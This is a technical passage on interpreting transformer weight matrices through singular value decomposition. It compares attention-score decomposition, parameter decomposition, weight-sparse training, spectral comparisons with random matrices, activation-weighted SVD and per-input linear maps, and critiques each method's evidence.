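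One experiment applied this to Pythia-160M, a small open model with saved checkpoints from throughout its training. In its one prompt, Simon and Andrew are working at a restaurant and Simon decides to give a basketball to someone, so the next word should be "Andrew". The experiment covered 12 heads that earlier research had linked to this task. By the end of training, a typical head needed only one to four singular directions to reach the total, fewer than at the start, though some heads were much less sparse than others. Across 128 similar prompts in GPT-2, the counts were also small for most heads.

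The largest terms often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values, so a few large singular values don't explain the sparsity. Keeping only the top singular directions could therefore remove the ones that matter for a task.

As a further control, the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values. To measure how evenly the $n$ terms $c_k$ share the score, they used

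$$S = \frac{\big(\frac1n\sum_k|c_k|\big)^2}{\frac1n\sum_k c_k^2},$$

which is 1 if all terms have equal size and $1/n$ if only one is nonzero. In Pythia, $S$ fell during training, but the fall disappeared after the random rotation. The sparsity therefore depends on which directions the singular vectors point in, and not only on the singular values.

The counts are weaker evidence than $S$ because positive and negative terms cancel. If a head's 64 terms were independent random numbers centred on zero and had a typical positive sum, the three or four largest would usually be enough to reach it. The control for $S$ rotates the singular vectors, which produces a different matrix from the one the model uses, so it doesn't test whether another decomposition of the real matrix would be just as sparse.

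Even perfect sparsity would not prove that a singular vector matches a feature. In the worked example, the attention score has a single term even though the detector's cosine with $x_1$ is 0.8. If $x_2$ were $(0.96, 0.28)$, the detector would be $(0.28, -0.96)$ and its cosine with $x_1$ would be only 0.28, but the score would still have a single term. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that some singular vectors may match directions that many features share, rather than individual features. The sparsity found by sparse attention decomposition is still evidence for alignment, because the scores could have turned out not to be sparse.

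The theorems and these tests concern only QK matrices, so the theory is strongest where vocabulary projection works worst.

### More features than a head can separate

A head may have to respond to more pairs of features than it has singular directions. Franco and colleagues tested this with a toy head of dimension 5 that had to attend to between five and ten pairs. The pairs with the highest targets still matched one singular direction each, while the remaining pairs all shared the direction with the smallest singular value. Heads of dimension 10 with up to 20 pairs behaved the same way.

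When pairs share a direction, the head may attend when the query feature of one pair meets the key feature of another. If trained language models behave similarly, the directions with the smallest singular values are the least likely to represent one feature each. But in Pythia, these directions often supplied the largest part of the attention score. So a sparse score may involve several features even if it has only one large term.

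### Decompositions without perpendicular directions

Another response to superposition is to stop requiring perpendicular directions. Suppose a matrix reads three features $x_1, x_2, x_3$ that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, and writes a separate perpendicular direction $a_k$ for each:

$$W = a_1x_1^\top + a_2x_2^\top + a_3x_3^\top.$$

This matrix has rank two and two equal singular values, so its SVD gives two arbitrary axes in the plane and does not reveal the three features. The sum above describes the features exactly, but infinitely many other sums of this kind equal the same matrix. Requiring perpendicular vectors normally makes the SVD unique, so a method that drops this requirement needs another way to choose a sum.

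Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published by Bushnaq and colleagues in May 2026, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder that makes the sum exact. The subcomponents can overlap and can outnumber the matrix's rank. The method trains them on real text so that as few as possible are necessary for each token.

A second network learns to predict how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by some number between $g$ and 1 and compares the model's output with the original. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ stays unchanged, while one with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. Training tests random combinations of these changes and combinations an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible. These tests are stricter than removing all the unnecessary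 subcomponents together. For example, if two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output the same, but removing only one changes it, so they have to count as necessary in VPD.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They started with 38,912 subcomponents for 24 matrices, whose SVDs have at most 18,432 singular directions. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were necessary per token. Because fewer subcomponents survived than there are singular directions, VPD may differ from the SVD here mainly because it can choose overlapping directions, not because it has more of them. Many of the subcomponents in attention layers also span several heads, so they could not be found with a separate SVD of each head.

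The reconstruction performs worse than the original model. The original has a loss of 2.71, and running all subcomponents without the remainder gives 2.72. Running only those with nonzero predicted importance gives 2.94, about the loss the original model reached after 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition is also robust only to moderate attacks. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination, but 25.3 after 160 steps. Setting every weight matrix to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

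VPD also needs text and training, while an SVD needs only the weights. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares VPD, on one MLP output matrix of GPT-2 small, with a method that approximates the matrix as a product of two matrices made mostly of zeros. Each rank-one part then reads from a few neurons and writes to a few coordinates of the stream. This method came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens, while the trained alternatives needed about a million. The original VPD stopped improving before it was accurate enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so Yan and colleagues used a modified version for that comparison.

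Their method has a data-free variant that minimises the error in the weights themselves. At high sparsity, this variant reproduced the weights more accurately than the version that used text. It reproduced the model's behaviour less accurately, because it used some of its limited number of connections for input directions that the model rarely receives.

Yan and colleagues compared a sparse decomposition with two exact controls, the SVD and a decomposition in a random orthogonal basis. Both controls needed more connections than the sparse version to reproduce the model's performance on several tasks. The measure counts connections, and a singular vector connects to almost every coordinate, so this result is not evidence that singular vectors match features poorly. Whether a write direction is sparse also depends on the coordinates chosen for the residual stream, and rotating those coordinates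 doesn't change what the model does.

### Training models with few connections

Weight-sparse training makes individual coordinates meaningful from the start, so there is less need to decompose the weights. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

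For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss low. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough for a person to check each one.

Even with sparse weights, some concepts in more complex tasks were spread over several nodes that also did other work. Some features also carry information in their size. For example, one coordinate represents how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. A very long list dilutes the average, and the model then closes the list with too few brackets. Someone who knew the coordinate only as "nesting depth" would not have predicted this error.

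The larger problem is computation, since Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability. They do not expect the method to reach the most capable models. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark feature in a sparse model and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark, but they describe this work as preliminary.

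In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights without choosing a task first. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. Each rule also had to work on ten new samples of text.

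| Model | Share of sampled nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, a dense language model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Even in the best model, 85 per cent of the sampled nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

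## Singular values and what the model uses on real inputs

In Pythia's attention heads, the directions that contributed most to an attention score often had some of the smallest singular values. The inputs must therefore have had large components along those directions, and measuring those components requires running the model on text.

### Gain times use

Squaring a direction's output, $\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)$, and averaging over many inputs gives

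$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u_i\cdot Wx)^2\big] = \sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i\cdot x)^2\big].$$

Because the write directions are perpendicular, these terms add up to the mean squared length of the whole output, $\mathbb{E}\|Wx\|^2$. Each singular direction therefore accounts for a definite share of that total.

In the running example, $W = 5\,u_1e_1^\top + 1\,u_2e_2^\top$. Suppose the three input coordinates have mean squares of 0.01, 4 and 9 over a large body of text. The first direction then has a mean squared output of $25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$, and the second has $1 \times 4 = 4$. The second direction therefore accounts for 94 per cent of the total mean squared output, even though its singular value is a fifth of the first direction's.

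The mean square of $v_i\cdot x$ is the sum of its squared mean and its variance. If the second coordinate were 2 for every token, its mean square would still be 4, but the direction would add the same vector at every token, as a bias does. The variance is a better measure of what a layer does differently from token to token.

In an attention head, the OV matrix acts on the attention-weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij}x_j$, so that is the input to measure. A direction that is common in the text contributes little to the head's output if the head rarely attends to the tokens that have it. Each term of a QK matrix depends on two tokens, and its mean square is $\sigma_k^2\,\mathbb{E}[(u_k\cdot x_i)^2(v_k\cdot x_j)^2]$. This overstates the effect of some terms on attention, because the softmax cancels whatever is the same for every source token.

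### Weighting the decomposition by the inputs

Researchers who compress language models replace a weight matrix $W$ with a low-rank matrix $W'$ and want the outputs to stay close on real text. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) gives the usual measure of the change in outputs, $\|WX - W'X\|_F$, where the columns of $X$ are inputs recorded from the model and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A plain truncated SVD minimises $\|W - W'\|_F$ instead, which treats all input directions as equally common.

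*SVD-LLM* (2024) introduced a way to minimise the damage on recorded inputs exactly:

1. Run the model on a random set of sentences and record the matrix's inputs $X$.
2. Factor $XX^\top = SS^\top$, where $S$ is a triangular matrix that acts as a square root.
3. Take the SVD of $WS$ and drop the smallest terms.
4. Multiply the result by $S^{-1}$ to undo the weighting.

This works because the rows of $S^{-1}X$ are orthonormal, so $\|WX - W'X\|_F = \|WS - W'S\|_F$ and the Eckart–Young theorem applies to $WS$. Dropping a term whose weighted singular value is $\tau$ adds $\tau^2$ to the squared error.

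If the coordinates in the running example are uncorrelated, then $S$ is diagonal with entries 0.1, 2 and 3 (after dividing $XX^\top$ by the number of tokens, which doesn't change the directions). The weighted matrix is $0.5\,u_1e_1^\top + 2\,u_2e_2^\top$, so the best rank-one approximation now keeps the second direction. The squared singular values are 0.25 and 4, the same numbers as before.

They agree because the read directions in this example are uncorrelated. With correlated inputs, the weighted SVD can find better directions. Let $W = 2\,u_1e_1^\top + 1\,u_2e_2^\top$, and suppose the two input coordinates are nearly always equal, so the output is close to a multiple of $2u_1 + u_2$. Keeping one plain singular direction loses at least a fifth of the squared output. The weighted SVD finds a single direction that reads the shared value and writes $2u_1 + u_2$, which loses almost nothing.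 ASVD, an earlier compression method that *SVD-LLM V2* describes, scales the matrix only by a diagonal matrix, so it can correct for the size of each coordinate but not for correlations between them.

*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out that in the weighted SVD, the output directions are still orthonormal after step 4, but the read directions are no longer perpendicular. The readings do remain uncorrelated over the recorded text. A practical advantage is that rescaling the input coordinates and adjusting $W$ to match changes neither the readings nor the weighted singular values. So it doesn't matter here whether one folds in the normalisation scales, though doing so can reorder a plain SVD.

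The larger drawback is that the directions now describe the model together with a sample of text. A direction that matters for code may rank near the bottom if the sample is English prose. Even in a well-chosen sample, a mean square gives little weight to rare events. A component of size 10 on one token in 10,000, and zero on the rest, has a mean square of only 0.01. For interpretation, a reasonable compromise is to keep the plain singular directions and rank them by $\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[(v_i\cdot x)^2]$. The text then affects only the order of the directions, not the directions themselves or their token lists.

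### Comparing a trained matrix with a random one

It may be possible to guess from the weights alone which directions training has shaped. A random matrix already has a range of singular values, so a large gain is not in itself a sign of learning. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes that range. Take a large matrix with $n$ rows and $m \le n$ columns, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Its singular values lie almost entirely between

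$$\nu_- = s\,(\sqrt n - \sqrt m) \quad\text{and}\quad \nu_+ = s\,(\sqrt n + \sqrt m),$$

and within those bounds their density is

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{\pi s^2 m\,\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_+^2 - \nu^2)(\nu^2 - \nu_-^2)}.$$

BERT's MLP input matrices have 3,072 rows and 768 columns. Before training, the singular values of such a matrix range roughly from a multiple of $\sqrt{3072} - \sqrt{768}$ to the same multiple of $\sqrt{3072} + \sqrt{768}$. Since $\sqrt{3072}$ is twice $\sqrt{768}$, the largest is about three times the smallest. For a square matrix, the lower end of this range is zero, so no singular value can fall below it.

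Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared these bounds with the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. They treated agreement with the law as a sign of randomness and departures from it as a sign of learning. Earlier work on neural networks had already found large outliers. More surprisingly, some matrices also had singular values below the lower bound.

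| Matrix | Departures in Pythia-410M | Departures in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | large end | large end |
| Key and value | large end | both ends |
| Attention output | none | none |
| MLP input (with the gate in Llama) | both ends | both ends |
| MLP output | both ends | none at the small end |

These matrices contain all heads side by side, as the model stores them, so the results do not apply directly to the OV and QK matrices of single heads. Llama's key and value matrices can have small outliers because grouped-query attention makes them non-square.

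Staats and colleagues tested whether the outliers relate to real inputs by comparing each read direction $v_k$ with the eigenvectors $f_j$ of the covariance matrix of that layer's inputs. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and the inputs' components along them are uncorrelated. The overlap of $v_k$ is its largest cosine with any of them. In the MLP input matrix of BERT's block 10, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the largest and smallest singular values and was considerably lower in between. A random direction in 768 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.12. In Pythia, the overlap for large singular values appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, while the overlap for small ones appeared much later.

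Overlap doesn't show that the model uses a direction, because the measure takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the inputs hardly vary. Even when the match is with a high-variance eigenvector, a small gain has two possible explanations. The layer might need only a moderate output from a very large input. For instance, to write outputs of size 1 from inputs of size 10 and 0.5, a matrix needs gains of 0.1 and 2. Or training might have lowered the gain because the layer should ignore that input.

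Removing the small singular values helps to separate these explanations. If they are small because the model is suppressing useless inputs, removing them should do no harm. Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured perplexity on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Removing the top tenth always did serious damage. For query, key and value matrices, removing lower groups did less damage. But for MLP input and output matrices, removing the bottom tenth hurt more than removing a tenth from the middle, so at least some of the small singular values in these matrices help the model predict text.

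*Small Singular Values Matter* reports a second experiment, on BERT with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning left accuracy within the spread of five random seeds, but removing them after fine-tuning reduced it sharply. The published version (NeurIPS 2025) adds that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten groups.

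Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important through fine-tuning. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because fine-tuning can repair the damage from removing directions only if they are removed beforehand. The Pythia result is also evidence against their conclusion, since that model had no fine-tuning. They also suggest that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment, but BoolQ accuracy is weak evidence about alignment.

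A direction may matter to the network even if its singular value fits the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues describe training two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. One trained normally and reached 53 per cent accuracy. The other trained in a regime that keeps the weights close to their random starting values, and reached 44 per cent. Removing the smallest 20 per cent of singular values barely affected the first network but clearly damaged the second. Later layers can come to depend on the details of an earlier random matrix. Comparing a spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law can therefore show where training has changed it, but can't establish that the network ignores the directions inside the law's bounds.

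### Small outputs that change the prediction

Even gain times use is incomplete, because it weights all output directions equally and the rest of the model does not. The difference is easiest to see in the unembedding matrix, since only the softmax comes after it. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studied ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with up to about 8 billion parameters.

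Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each. Raise one logit by $\epsilon$ and lower the other by $\epsilon$. The squared change in the logits is $2\epsilon^2$, and the change in the prediction, measured by KL divergence, is about $\epsilon^2/2$. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect on the prediction. In general, for a small change $\delta\ell$ to the logits, the KL divergence is approximately

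$$F = \tfrac12\sum_{t<t'} p_t\,p_{t'}\,(\delta\ell_t - \delta\ell_{t'})^2,$$

which gives most of the weight to pairs of likely tokens. A direction has a small singular value when the vocabulary as a whole differs little along it. The few likely tokens may still differ along it.

Xu took the final stream vector at the 128th token of each of 1,024 web documents and replaced its component along the bottom 5 per cent of singular directions with an average value. For comparison, Xu made the same replacement in random subspaces of equal dimension, rescaling each change to the same length. Changes along the bottom directions moved the logits less than the random changes, but on average they affected the prediction and the loss several times as much.

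The effect varied a lot between documents. Per unit of logit change, the bottom directions affected the prediction more than random ones in 83 to 93 per cent of documents, but their total effect was larger in only 47 to 68 per cent. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss, so these directions seem to matter a lot on some texts and little on many others. Over most of the spectrum, the effect per unit of logit change stayed within about a factor of two of random, and it rose steeply only in the last few bands.

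The result is also relevant to Miyashita's token lists, which covered the first 30 directions of the unembedding. Xu studied directions at the opposite end of the spectrum. When Xu truncated the unembedding by singular value, the logits changed less than under random truncation, but the loss rose more. Truncating the same directions by their effect on the prediction did better than random truncation. This is consistent with the success of learned masks that choose directions by their effect on the model's output.

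### Splitting a matrix into tiles

In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) of Aquin Labs argue that a single SVD of a whole matrix summarises it poorly, and that SVDs of smaller pieces give directions the model uses more. They tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They split the columns of a weight matrix into blocks, called tiles, and take the SVD of each. The MLP output matrix has 9,216 columns, one per neuron, so the default tile width of 512 gives 18 tiles. Keeping the top two directions from each tile gives 36 directions.

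To measure use, they run the model on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2 and record what the layer writes, $\Delta h$. The score of a write direction $u$ is

$$L(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\Delta h\cdot u)^2}{\|\Delta h\|^2}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(\Delta h\cdot \tilde u)^2}{\|\Delta h\|^2}\right],$$

where $\tilde u$ is a random direction. (A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero.) The first term is the average share of the layer's squared output that lies along $u$. Manvi and Tajreen score the output of the full matrix, not of the tile, because a tile with a single column writes along only one direction and would always get a perfect score. They then average over the directions and compare with the same number from a whole-matrix SVD.

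| Layer | MLP output, whole matrix | MLP output, tiled | Attention output, whole matrix | Attention output, tiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.126 | 0.080 | 0.192 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.346 |
| 12 | 0.015 | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.202 |
| 18 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.102 | 0.383 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.146 |

In layer 12 the tiled directions score eight times as high on the MLP output as the whole-matrix SVD directions, 0.122 against 0.015, but the measure limits how high the SVD directions can score. The write directions of a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular, so their shares of the output cannot add up to more than 1, and 36 of them cannot average more than $1/36 \approx 0.028$. Their score of 0.015 means they together hold a little over half of the layer's squared output. Directions from different tiles need not be perpendicular. At the default settings, the shares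 of the 36 tiled directions add up to about 4.4, which is possible only if many of them point in similar directions, so that the same output is counted several times. If one direction held 12 per cent of the output and all 18 tiles returned it, tiling would get a high score for finding a single direction. A fairer comparison would measure how much of the output each set of directions can reconstruct. Manvi and Tajreen measure this for the tiled directions, but compare them with a random set, not with the whole-matrix SVD.

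Tiling also depends on choices that don't affect what the model computes. Reordering an MLP layer's neurons, along with their weights, changes which neurons share a tile but not the model's behaviour. For matrices that read from the residual stream, tiling splits up the stream's coordinates, which makes the directions depend on the basis.

The headline result is that tiled SVD passed on all 182 matrices tested, seven in each of the 26 layers. The tests are easy to pass:

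- The tiled directions must beat random ones by 0.005, or by 0.002 for some matrices, and may fall slightly short of single columns.
- They do not have to beat the whole-matrix SVD, only to come close enough.
- Adding a write direction to the stream must change the logits roughly as its vocabulary projection predicts. A rank correlation of 0.05 is enough, as are two shared tokens in the two top-20 lists.
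- This last test applies only to the two matrices that write to the stream, and only from layer 6 onwards. Manvi and Tajreen justify the exemption for earlier layers by the weak correlations they found there.

The program also tries several tile widths and keeps the best trial that passes. The raw weights failed for two of the seven matrix types, the MLP's ungated input (up) matrix and the attention value matrix, so Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with maps estimated partly from activations. After this much selection, 182 passes out of 182 are weak evidence for the method. Running the same search on shuffled weights would show how often it passes by chance.

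The correlations behind the third test are more useful than the pass rate. For MLP output directions, predicted and actual logit changes had a correlation of about −0.03 to 0.07 in layers 0 to 5, 0.15 to 0.54 in layers 9 to 12, and 0.91 in the last layer. Vocabulary projection therefore predicted the effect of these directions well only at the very end of the model.

### One linear map for one input

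All these methods start from a fixed matrix and then ask how inputs use it. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from a single input and computes a matrix that reproduces what the whole model did with it. The nonlinear parts of a transformer can each be written as $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. In a gated MLP, for example, $A(x)$ is $W_{out}D(x)W_{up}$. Golden freezes the normalisation factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear part of each activation function at the values they take for one text. The rest of the computation is linear, so the final output vector is

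$$y = \sum_i J_i\,x_i,$$

with one square matrix $J_i$ for each input token's embedding $x_i$. For models up to Qwen 3 14B, the sum matched the real output with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. For Llama 3.2 3B and a text of eight tokens, the computation takes about ten seconds.

The SVD of each $J_i$ pairs read directions at the first layer with write directions at the last. Golden gave Llama 3.2 3B the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", and the model predicted "most". The leading write directions project to candidates for the next word, including "most" and "first". The read directions match input tokens such as "bridge" and "Marin", but also some tokens with no clear relation to the text.

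One direction dominates each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Here too, the singular values alone don't show that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation, as Golden concludes, because each direction's contribution also depends on the input. For example, singular values of 10 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.01, but the two directions contribute equally if the token's embedding has a component of 0.1 along the first read direction and 1 along the second. Since the input is known here, one could compute each contribution $\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_i)$ exactly instead of inferring it from the singular values.

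More than one matrix can also reproduce the output exactly. Suppose a gated unit computes $y = x_1x_2$, and the input is $(2, 3)$. Freezing the first factor gives $y = 2x_2$, which reads only $x_2$. Freezing the second gives $y = 3x_1$, which reads only $x_1$. Both give the correct output of 6, but their read directions are perpendicular. The ordinary gradient, $(3, 2)$, includes both effects, but its dot product with the input is 12. Golden's read directions therefore depend partly on the choice of what to freeze. Freezing the attention weights, in particular, leaves out how the QK matrices determine which tokens attend to which.

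Golden adds that the matrices change sharply even a short distance from the input, so they do not predict what the model would do with a slightly different text. In three pilot examples, Golden computed the matrix of an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its output into the model's processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This suggests that the matrix holds information about the original prediction, but three examples are too few to show how reliably that information transfers.

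The SVD of a fixed weight matrix applies to every input but covers only one step of the computation. Golden's matrices include every layer and the actual gates and attention weights, but only for one text. Showing that a model generally uses a direction requires keeping that direction fixed and measuring its activity over many texts.

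## Combining singular directions with activations and probes

A model's weights determine what each singular direction would do with any input, but not which inputs it receives. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, for example, Molina found a head that reads words such as "Dairy" and "farm" and writes ones such as "USDA" and "cows". The weights alone don't show whether the head ever attends to farm words in real text, or whether those tokens still have a large component along the read direction at the last layer. To find out, a researcher has to run the model and record what the head receives.

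### Finding what triggers a direction

The procedure below puts together steps from several published experiments. The sequence as a whole is a suggestion, not a published protocol.

1. Run the model on a varied sample of text and record the vector $x$ that the weight matrix multiplies at each token.
2. For each read direction, compute the reading $c_k = v_k\cdot x$.
3. Collect the passages with the largest positive and largest negative readings, and add some passages at random.
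4. Describe what the positive passages have in common, do the same for the negative ones, and test both descriptions on new text.
5. If the write direction lies in the residual stream, name its two ends by vocabulary projection, and pair each end with the trigger of the same sign.

The last step works because the component adds $\sigma_kc_ku_k$ to its output. A positive reading pushes the output towards the positive end of $u_k$, and a negative reading towards the other end.

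Readings can also show that the model uses only one end of a direction. Suppose a write direction has fire words at its positive end and ice words at its negative end, and its readings on real text range from 4 to 8. The component then always writes towards fire, and a reading of 4 means only that it does so less strongly than on the average token. It therefore helps to report the mean and spread of the readings next to the extreme passages.

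Manvi and Tajreen compute readings on real text and correlate them with how much the matrix writes along the paired direction. They point out that the correlation is nearly perfect by construction, since it restates the SVD. A meaningless direction would give the same correlation, so the check is no evidence that a direction is meaningful.

Maximally activating examples, the passages with the largest readings, can also mislead. They show only the extremes, and both people and the language models that do the labelling easily find a theme in a handful of texts. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that scores for how well a generated explanation matches a feature's activations do not separate trained transformers from random ones. The blind comparison with randomly rotated directions, suggested above for token lists, would be a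 fair test here too.

### An earlier version for images

Researchers projected activations onto singular vectors in other networks before they did so in language models. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) used the method on convolutional networks, which classify images by sliding small filters across them. They flattened each filter into one row of a matrix. In a small network for handwritten digits, the first layer had 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, which gives a 32 × 9 matrix with nine singular directions. Each 3 × 3 patch of the image is an input vector $x$, and its "signal" along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x)$.

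Praggastis and colleagues averaged each signal over all patches of an image. A direction counted as significant for an image if its average exceeded a threshold, and as significant for a class if this held for at least 75 per cent of the class's images. Directions that were significant for many digits presumably track general shapes, while those significant for only one digit help distinguish that digit from the others. However, signals of opposite sign cancel in the average. If half the patches have a signal of $+3$ and the other half $-3$, the average is zero, the same as for an image that never activates the direction. They acknowledge that the average also loses information about where a signal occurs.

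The choice of matrix also mattered. One could instead write the convolution as a matrix that acts on the whole image. For the second layer of the image network VGG-16, that matrix has about 3.2 million singular values, while the matrix of filters has 64. Transformers avoid this choice because their weights already act on one token at a time. Brown later asked whether the linear residual stream should make the method work better in transformers than in image networks. He also reported that singular directions in the image models were sometimes more interpretable than neurons.

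### When the input is the residual stream

For an MLP input matrix, the recorded input is the normalised residual stream just before the layer. The read direction has a token list, so its trigger can be described in two independent ways, from the vocabulary and from real passages. If the two descriptions agree, the direction's name is more credible. The write direction is a pattern over neurons and has no token list, so the descriptions show what the layer detects but not how that affects its output.

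An OV matrix has both sides in the stream, which makes it the easiest case. The trigger is on the source token $j$ and the effect is on the destination token $i$, where the head adds

$$A_{ij}\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j)\,u_k.$$

It helps to list the top passages by $v_k\cdot x_j$ and, separately, by $A_{ij}\,(v_k\cdot x_j)$. A token that appears only in the first list has the property the direction reads, but the head rarely attends to it. Ahmad and colleagues averaged the readings of individual tokens along one such direction in head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, for names and for action words.

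A QK direction contributes $\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$ to the attention score, which depends on two tokens, so the examples to collect are pairs of tokens rather than single tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 such pairs, and it makes sense to keep only those that receive more than an equal share of attention. It also makes sense to subtract the average contribution of the other source tokens, since adding the same amount to every source token's score doesn't change the softmax output.

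There is some evidence that these contributions reveal features. In Franco and colleagues' toy model, where the features are known, a singular direction's contribution to the attention score rose and fell with the strength of the matching feature pair in the input. When none of the relevant features was present, the score was spread over many directions. The decomposition needs only one run of the model per prompt, which Franco and colleagues consider its main practical advantage over probes and sparse autoencoders. Franco and Crovella had already distinguished this use of the SVD from earlier work that studied the matrices alone.

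### When the input is a vector of neurons

The MLP output matrix multiplies the vector $h$ of hidden neuron activations. Its read directions $v_k$ are patterns over neurons and have no token lists, so interpreting them requires looking at the passages with the largest readings $v_k\cdot h$ or the neurons with the largest entries in $v_k$.

Readings from neuron activations are harder to interpret than readings from the residual stream. Neuron activations in GPT-2 are mostly positive or close to zero, so a reading is roughly the weighted activation of one group of neurons minus that of another. With $v = (0.8, -0.6)$, a token that activates neither neuron has a reading of 0, and so does a token with activations $(3, 4)$, because $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. A small reading can therefore mean that the neurons were inactive or that strong activations cancelled out. Checking the individual activations distinguishes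 the two cases.

Individual neurons are an alternative to singular directions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and they trace circuits through neurons directly. If a few neurons account for a layer's effect on a token, mixing thousands of them into singular directions could make the explanation longer. But singular directions can isolate the part of the activations $h$ that affects the layer's output, which single neurons can't. The read directions of $W_{out}$ span exactly this part. In GPT-2 small, a layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of $h$ have no effect on the output.

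Tracing an MLP layer from a readable trigger to a readable effect requires connecting read directions of $W_{in}$ with write directions of $W_{out}$. They can't be matched by rank, because a layer's third input direction, for example, has no special connection to its third output direction. *Transforming Rank* (2026) compared the neuron patterns that the input matrices of GPT-2 medium write with those that the output matrices read. On a scale where 1 means no more alignment than chance, the average over 24 layers was 0.96. Small groups of about twenty directions, out of 1,024 in a layer, reached values near 3 and 5.

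Activations could show which triggers and effects occur together, though not which neurons connect them. One could record the input and output readings on the same tokens and list, for each output direction, the input directions whose readings best predict its own. This too is a suggestion, not a published experiment.

### Detector-effector units

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak build a complete method on their detector-effector units, the singular directions of MLP matrices. The detector is the read direction and the effector is the write direction.

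Their framework, Native Network Anatomy, requires no training. Its second part, Subspace Contribution Analysis, measures how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. For an MLP output matrix, one can write such a contribution down from the logit-lens formula. If $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$ and $s$ is the final normaliser, unit $k$ changes that token's logit by

$$\frac{1}{s}\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot h)\,\big(w_t\cdot \Gamma C\,u_k\big).$$

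This formula is derived here for illustration, not quoted from their definition. It combines a unit's gain, its reading on the current token and the effect of its write direction on one word, so a direction with a small singular value can still rank first if the other two are large. The units' contributions add up to the layer's direct effect, apart from the bias. Like any use of the logit lens, the formula leaves out effects that pass through later layers.

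Xue and Andrzejak report that, for the GPT-2 family, they save orders of magnitude in computation compared with methods that need training, such as sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders. Transcoders learn to imitate MLP layers using units that are rarely active. The reported saving is plausible because, by a rough count of operations, the SVDs of all 24 MLP matrices in GPT-2 small take about as much arithmetic as running the model on 3,000 tokens, while a sparse autoencoder typically trains on many millions.

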